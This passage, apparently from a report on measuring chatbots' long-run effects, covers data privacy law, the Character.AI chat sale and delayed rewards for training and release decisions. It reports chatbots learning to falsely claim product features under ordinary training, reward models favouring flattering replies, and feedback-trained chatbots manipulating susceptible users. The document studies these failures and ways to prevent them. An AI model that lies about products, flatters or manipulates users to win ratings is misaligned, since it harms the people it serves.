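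A company also has to decide whether a record is a single conversation or all of a user's data. *Urania* protects single conversations, so its guarantee is much weaker for someone who has had 200 of them. Google's Recorder system protects everything a user contributes to a result, with ε = 1. A long-run study needs the second kind of protection because it combines many conversations from the same person.

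### What the law allows

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals, but the law also governs the data behind it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers scientific research with a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. Health data includes information that reveals a person's mental health, so a label marking a user as probably depressed would likely count, even if the user had never mentioned a diagnosis.

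The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. It treats later scientific research as compatible if there are safeguards, and its preamble says such research can be privately funded. It is less certain that this covers a company's routine product tests. A company has a stronger legal case if it tells users from the start that it will study their long-run wellbeing.

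The regulation sets no fixed number of months for keeping data. A company may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires, or longer for research with safeguards. A six-month study is a reason to keep the link between surveys and accounts for six months plus the time needed for analysis, but not indefinitely. (The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so a company should check the current text.)

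People can withdraw consent at any time and, in many cases, have their data erased. An exception applies when erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it, but a commercial study may not qualify. Erasure can also bias the results, because people who had a bad experience may be the most likely to delete their data. Researchers can reduce the loss by calculating group averages at dates set in advance, which they can keep if the averages are truly anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous results.

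When an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16, which member states can lower to 13. Below that age, a parent must consent. In the United States, federal rules generally require a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, and limit how long the service can keep it. Researchers often avoid these difficulties by excluding minors, as both studies by OpenAI and MIT did. That protects teenagers' privacy but leaves little evidence about how chatbots affect them.

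### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users also have to consider who might own their data later. Character.AI's users talked to fictional characters for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, that archive became one of the assets up for sale.

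Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and some recorded what people had told characters posing as therapists and doctors. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, so a buyer could acquire the company's judgments about its users as well as their chats.

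Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). A draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions for user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

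Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the company tried to keep the backer of the opening $10 million bid secret until the judge made it reveal that the backer was an investment firm. The same bidder won the auction with more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chats, and that no data from under-18s will transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

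The company has a point about continuity, because deleting everything would take companions away from people who are attached to them. But the transfer gives their most private conversations to an owner they didn't choose. Asking each user to agree before their history moves, and deleting the histories of those who don't, would respect both concerns.

A company running a long-run study can reduce the same risk by deleting its research copy of the chats as soon as it has the labels it needs. It can also have a university hold the key that links those labels to accounts, and destroy the key when the study ends. A promise in the consent form never to sell the data is also worth making, but it protects users less than deletion does, because the company may be bankrupt by the time anyone needs to enforce it.

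## Using delayed measures in training and release decisions

If a six-month study shows that one version of a chatbot leaves people worse off than another, the company can use that delayed outcome as a training reward, as a limit on training, or as a test that a new version must pass before release.

| Use | What the company does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Trains the chatbot to raise a prediction of the outcome | Favour replies that a model predicts users will be glad of in a month | The chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the prediction |
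| Constraint | Trains for something else, within a limit | Raise approval, but keep flattery below a set rate | It covers only the harms somebody thought to limit |
| Release test | Measures the outcome in a trial and blocks versions that do badly | Survey people's wellbeing after eight weeks | It is slow and doesn't say what to fix |

Recommender systems offer the most experience with rewards, although companies have mainly used them to increase engagement and retention.

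### Crediting a recommendation with what follows

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, found return visits too rare and too slow to train on directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how the company used earlier signs instead. When someone opens a recommended Pin, the system credits that Pin with the useful things the person does next:

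reward = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the value of the next action, *r*₂ the value of the one after it, and so on. The number *γ* is at most 1, and values below 1 give later actions less credit. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and a save or a download is worth 1 point. A Pin that leads to a save at the first step and a download at the third earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 points. The ranking model learns to predict this reward and adds the prediction to each Pin's score.

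Pinterest also tried penalizing Pins that people open and leave almost immediately, and giving extra training weight to Pins that interest people in a new subject. It tested each change on its home feed, usually for three to four weeks. A "successful session" is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| Change | Successful sessions | Another result |
|---|---|---|
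| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for quickly abandoned Pins | +0.16% | Time in the app +0.35% |
| Extra weight for new interests | +0.1% | Time in the app +0.15% |

Pinterest's penalty for abandoned Pins at first counted a Pin as abandoned if the user closed it within a second. The home feed's average results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging and returning less, a problem that a release decision based on the early averages would have missed. After Pinterest shortened the cut-off to half a second for these users, the trends became positive for both less active and more active users.

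None of these results measures welfare. Pinterest treats longer sessions as a good sign because people return sooner after them. A chatbot company that copied this approach could reward replies that prolong confusion or attachment. It would do better to reward a reply when later evidence shows that it helped, such as code that passes its tests three messages later.

### Learning before the outcome is complete

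Spotify had a similar problem with podcasts. It ranked them by

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days if they do

A show that 40% of people try and then play on 2 days scores 0.8 (0.4 × 2). One that only 10% try but then play on 12 days scores 1.2 (0.1 × 12), so it ranks higher. But Spotify estimated listening days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so newer shows all got a default value.

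Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe how Spotify stopped waiting. Their method uses past shows to learn how listening usually develops, then updates its estimate for a new show every day. For a single number, the calculation reduces to

estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *d*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

where *m* is the average for past shows, *s* is how much shows differ, *d* is the figure suggested by the new show's early listeners, and *e* is the uncertainty in *d*. Suppose past shows averaged 6 days with an *s* of 3, and early listening to a new show suggests 12. If *e* is 3 after ten days, the estimate is 9 days. If *e* has fallen to 1 after a month, the estimate is 11.4.

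Spotify compared the two methods in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, the new method produced over 50% more days of listening for each time a show appeared on a user's screen, counted over the following 60 days. Across all shows in that part of the app, the gain was 7%. Slightly fewer recommendations led people to try a show, so a team judged on first-time listens would have seen a small loss.

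Bandit algorithms, which give the paper its title, learn which option is best while choosing among them, and sometimes try an uncertain option to learn more about it. The version in Spotify's test gained its advantage by learning sooner from listening that was happening anyway, and didn't deliberately try uncertain options.

A chatbot company could do the same with career advice. It could ask people after a week whether they had applied for a job, after a month whether they had had an interview, and after six months whether they were glad they made the move. Each answer would update the estimate for that version of the chatbot, so the company could withdraw a bad version early. But the method depends on good past data. In simulations with Spotify's data, when the method started without knowledge of past shows, it did about as badly as waiting the full 60 days. Like the surrogate index, it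 could also give wrong estimates if a new chatbot affects people differently from the old one.

### Training on survey answers

A company can also train directly on users' survey answers. The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of viewers who see the question respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

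Questionnaire answers are so few that they would have almost no influence on the model if they were mixed in with clicks and viewing time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model with a separate part that learns from these answers to place satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. A further training step moves the main ranking towards that order. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both parts.

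Kuaishou surveys users while they watch a video, so its model predicts immediate satisfaction. To train on later answers, a chatbot company could ask people a month after a conversation whether they would follow the advice again. It could then train a reward model to predict the answer from the conversation and use the prediction as one reward among several.

The prediction could look accurate for the wrong reason. A month later, most people who asked for a recipe will be satisfied, while people who asked about a divorce often won't be, whatever the chatbot said. A model that had learned only this difference would predict survey answers fairly well, but it would be useless in training, where it has to choose between two replies to the same person's question. The company should therefore randomly vary the replies people get and check whether the model can predict which kind leads to better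 survey answers.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of longer-term reward for a chatbot. The cheapest scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how they turned out. In between is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, so that each reply can earn the change in the prediction:

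reward for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 60% after one reply and falls to 55% after the next, the replies score +10 and −5 points. The total is always the final prediction minus the first, so a chatbot can't score more by making the user feel worse and then better. This scoring doesn't help if the prediction is wrong. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers had validated them.

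### Feedback after simulated consequences

Developers can simulate the consequences of a conversation before anyone rates it, instead of waiting for the real ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks which one has it.

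In ordinary training, the rating comes at the end of the conversation, so a chatbot can earn a high score by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K. In hindsight training, the evaluator rates the chatbot only after the customer has decided what to buy and a language model has simulated what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television lacks 8K. Another language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training.

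The researchers scored the real benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose while the benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. They collected one rating right after the purchase decision and another after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

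| Result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Hindsight training works here because the chatbot's claims can change a customer's expectations of a television but not what the television can do. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, raising false hopes does not increase the chatbot's reward.

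Shopping outcomes are unusually easy to simulate because a product either has a feature such as 8K or doesn't. To simulate the effects of six months of emotional support, a model would have to know how such support affects friendships, which researchers are still trying to find out through long-run studies. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. Data from real trials could help developers build them.

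### When a score becomes a target

Rewards based on predictions share a problem: training changes the replies, and the prediction may fail on the new ones. Suppose a company drafts 16 replies to each message and sends the one its model expects users to value most. Predictions of survey answers on feeds typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers. If that also holds among the 16 drafts, the expected gain is

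0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 SD

because the highest of 16 random scores is, on average, 1.77 SD above the mean. That is a decent return from a weak model.

Now suppose one draft in 50 flatters the user. A flattering draft always gets the top score, but users later value it 0.5 SD less than an ordinary reply. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary reply.

| Drafts per message | If the correlation holds | If one draft in 50 flatters |
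|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.21 SD | +0.15 SD |
| 16 | +0.35 SD | +0.12 SD |
| 64 | +0.47 SD | −0.23 SD |

With four drafts, the flaw does little harm because usually none of them is flattering. With 64, there is usually a flattering draft to pick, and users end up worse off than if the company had sent a random draft. Across all drafts, the model's scores could still correlate positively with what users value, so a routine accuracy check might not reveal the problem. Reinforcement learning can worsen the problem by making flattering drafts more common.

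*CharacterFlywheel* reports that, on conversations from real users, the reward model for Meta's social chatbots preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. But in a live test, the depth of engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The new version had won only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from internal testers, which was a warning. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

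Meta caught the failure because the reward model was meant to raise engagement, which a seven-day test can measure. If a model that predicted wellbeing failed in the same way, a seven-day test would probably show nothing wrong.

Averages can also hide harm to vulnerable users. Researchers have found that training on user feedback can produce chatbots that manipulate the most susceptible users. A company therefore needs to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately and test whether the chatbot changes its behaviour when a user seems easy to influence.

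### Setting limits during training

A constraint avoids some of these problems because the chatbot earns nothing for going beyond the limit. For example, a company could maximize approval while allowing unjustified agreement in at most 2% of test conversations. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

approval − *λ* × (rate of unjustified agreement − 2%)

The developer raises *λ* while the rate is above 2% and lowers it when the rate is below 2%, stopping at zero. The penalty for flattery therefore keeps rising until the chatbot is back within the limit, whereas in an ordinary weighted score, enough extra approval can make up for any amount of flattery.

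Pinterest sets its ranking weights to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement unchanged, so the limit protects the short-term measure. A company that put welfare first would instead protect wellbeing and let engagement fall if necessary.

A company can't wait eight weeks during training to measure users' wellbeing, so the limits have to apply to behavior a grader can spot in a transcript, such as the unjustified agreement and manipulation that Anderson and colleagues want to restrict. A chatbot can still learn to satisfy the grader without improving, so the company should keep a second grader and a group of human readers out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

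Anderson and colleagues also consider the objection that companies could leave training unchanged and add modes, reminders and better instructions, which are quicker to change. They reply that such features will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o update gives their reply some support, because the company changed the model's instructions first but still had to restore an earlier version.

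### A release decision

Suppose a company has trained an update within its limits and tests it against the current version for eight weeks. The test yields about 8,500 wellbeing answers for each version.

| Measure | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Return visits | +1.2% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +3% |
| Wellbeing after eight weeks | −0.02 SD (95% interval −0.05 to +0.01) |

Before the test, the company decided not to accept a wellbeing loss of 0.03 SD or more. It will release the update only if the whole interval is above −0.03. The interval extends down to −0.05, so the update fails.

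Many companies would have released it, because both other measures improved and the interval for wellbeing includes zero, so the effect would not be significant in a conventional test. A weighted score could also support release. If each 1% rise in return visits or thumbs-up ratings counts for one point, as does each 0.01 SD of wellbeing, the total is 1.2 + 3 − 2 = +2.2.

The preset rule, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test, reverses the burden of proof by requiring clear evidence that any harm is smaller than the limit. Under a conventional test, only clear evidence of harm counts against release, so a company benefits from running a trial too small to find any. Under the preset rule, a small trial makes release harder because it is less likely to provide the required evidence.

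The rule also blocks harmless updates if the trial is too small. The table shows how often an update would pass, depending on its true effect.

| True effect on wellbeing | 8,500 answers per version | 17,400 answers | 70,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| −0.01 SD | 26% | 46% | 96% |
| −0.02 SD | 10% | 15% | 46% |
| −0.03 SD | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With 8,500 answers, an update that did no harm would fail half the time, so the company should have planned for at least 17,400. It shouldn't keep adding answers and rechecking until the update passes, because repeated checks give a harmful update more chances to pass by luck. It could instead run a larger trial with the size fixed in advance. If the estimate stayed at −0.02, the update would pass with about 77,000 answers per version.

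A better response might be to find out what caused the apparent loss. If the update combined a warmer tone with better memory, the company could test the two changes separately and release the one that passes.

Updates that each pass their test can still harm users over time. Five updates in a year, each with a true effect of −0.02 SD relative to the previous version, would add up to −0.10 SD if the effects accumulate. The company therefore also needs a comparison that stays fixed for the whole year.

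### Who should set the limit

Even an average loss of 0.03 SD could mean that 3% of users each lost a full standard deviation, which would be about 27 million of ChatGPT's reported weekly users. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a 0.03 SD reduction in political polarization and describes it as small but important. Wellbeing is a different outcome, but it would be inconsistent to treat a benefit of that size as important and ignore an equal harm.

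The people who choose the limit shouldn't be judged on growth. A product team with a target for daily users has a reason to pick a generous limit, or to dismiss wellbeing surveys as unreliable after the test. A separate group, including outside researchers and users, could set the limit and write down its reasons before the trial starts. Executives might still overrule the group, but they should have to do so in writing and tell the public. At Facebook, staff had to show that a safeguard wouldn't hurt the engagement target, and users learned of this only from leaked documents.

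The group also needs separate limits for people at higher risk, such as teenagers or heavy users of companionship features. If they make up a tenth of the 8,500 answers, the margin of error for their result is about 0.10 SD, far too wide to check a limit of 0.03 SD. The company would have to survey many more of them.

### How outsiders could check

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes rules that would let outsiders check whether feeds serve users' long-term interests. The rules are for recommender systems, but most have a chatbot equivalent.

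| Proposal for feeds | Possible version for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Publish the ranking system's inputs and weights | Publish the reward signals used in training and how much each one counts |
| Publish the measures of long-term value | Publish the survey questions, the delay and the release limit |
| Publish the measures used to judge product teams | Say whether the team has a target for daily users |
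| Run holdouts of at least 12 months continuously and publish the overall results | Withhold one feature or reward signal from a random group for a year |
| Let an independent auditor check the holdouts | Also let the auditor confirm that the company set its limit before the test |
| Measure and publish harms to at-risk groups | Report results separately for teenagers and heavy users |

The holdout needs the most adapting, because a chatbot company can't reasonably keep people on a year-old model. It could instead train two versions of every update, one with thumbs ratings and one without, and keep each person in the same group all year. Meta trained several versions side by side for its experiment with hearts, so a large company could do this. The difference between the groups would show the accumulated effect of training with the ratings. The company should continue the comparison after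 a change ends, because a product can keep responding to what it learned from users, as Luo and colleagues found with the bedtime campaign.

Outsiders would also need to agree on what counts as evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says predictions of long-term value must rest on preferences people have expressed, not on ambiguous behaviour. By that standard, Spotify's measure of listening days would not be enough on its own. Pinterest's saves are more likely to qualify, since the institute accepts some deliberate signals.

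Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require assessments of systemic risks and measures to reduce them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that platforms should develop metrics of long-term value as part of this work, and that having none would be a cause for concern. This recommendation is about how to apply the law to feeds, and it doesn't set a wellbeing limit for chatbots.

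Researchers can run some tests without a company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that reorders people's social media feeds as they browse, without the platform's permission. A similar extension could remove the closing question from a random half of participants' chatbot replies, to test whether such questions keep people talking longer than they want. It could test the effect of one behaviour, but it couldn't test an update before its release.

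### What chatbot companies have disclosed

The most detailed public accounts of training chatbots on user behaviour involve fast signals. For its social chatbots, Meta tried predicting five user reactions, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The data were noisy, so Meta used only two of the predictions, whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. The main reward came from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Meta's developers say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

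Slingshot chose between versions of its mental-health chatbot's instructions using a delayed measure, whether users returned the next day. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it didn't say how it would measure satisfaction, how long it would wait or how much the result would count. Anthropic has surveyed the same users six months apart, so a chatbot company can collect long-run outcomes. None of these accounts describes training a chatbot on an outcome measured weeks later.

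Companies could disclose much more about their release decisions without giving away how they train their models. They could publish the question they ask users, how long they wait before asking it, the limit they set, and how many updates have failed. If no update has ever failed, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether the limit is too loose.
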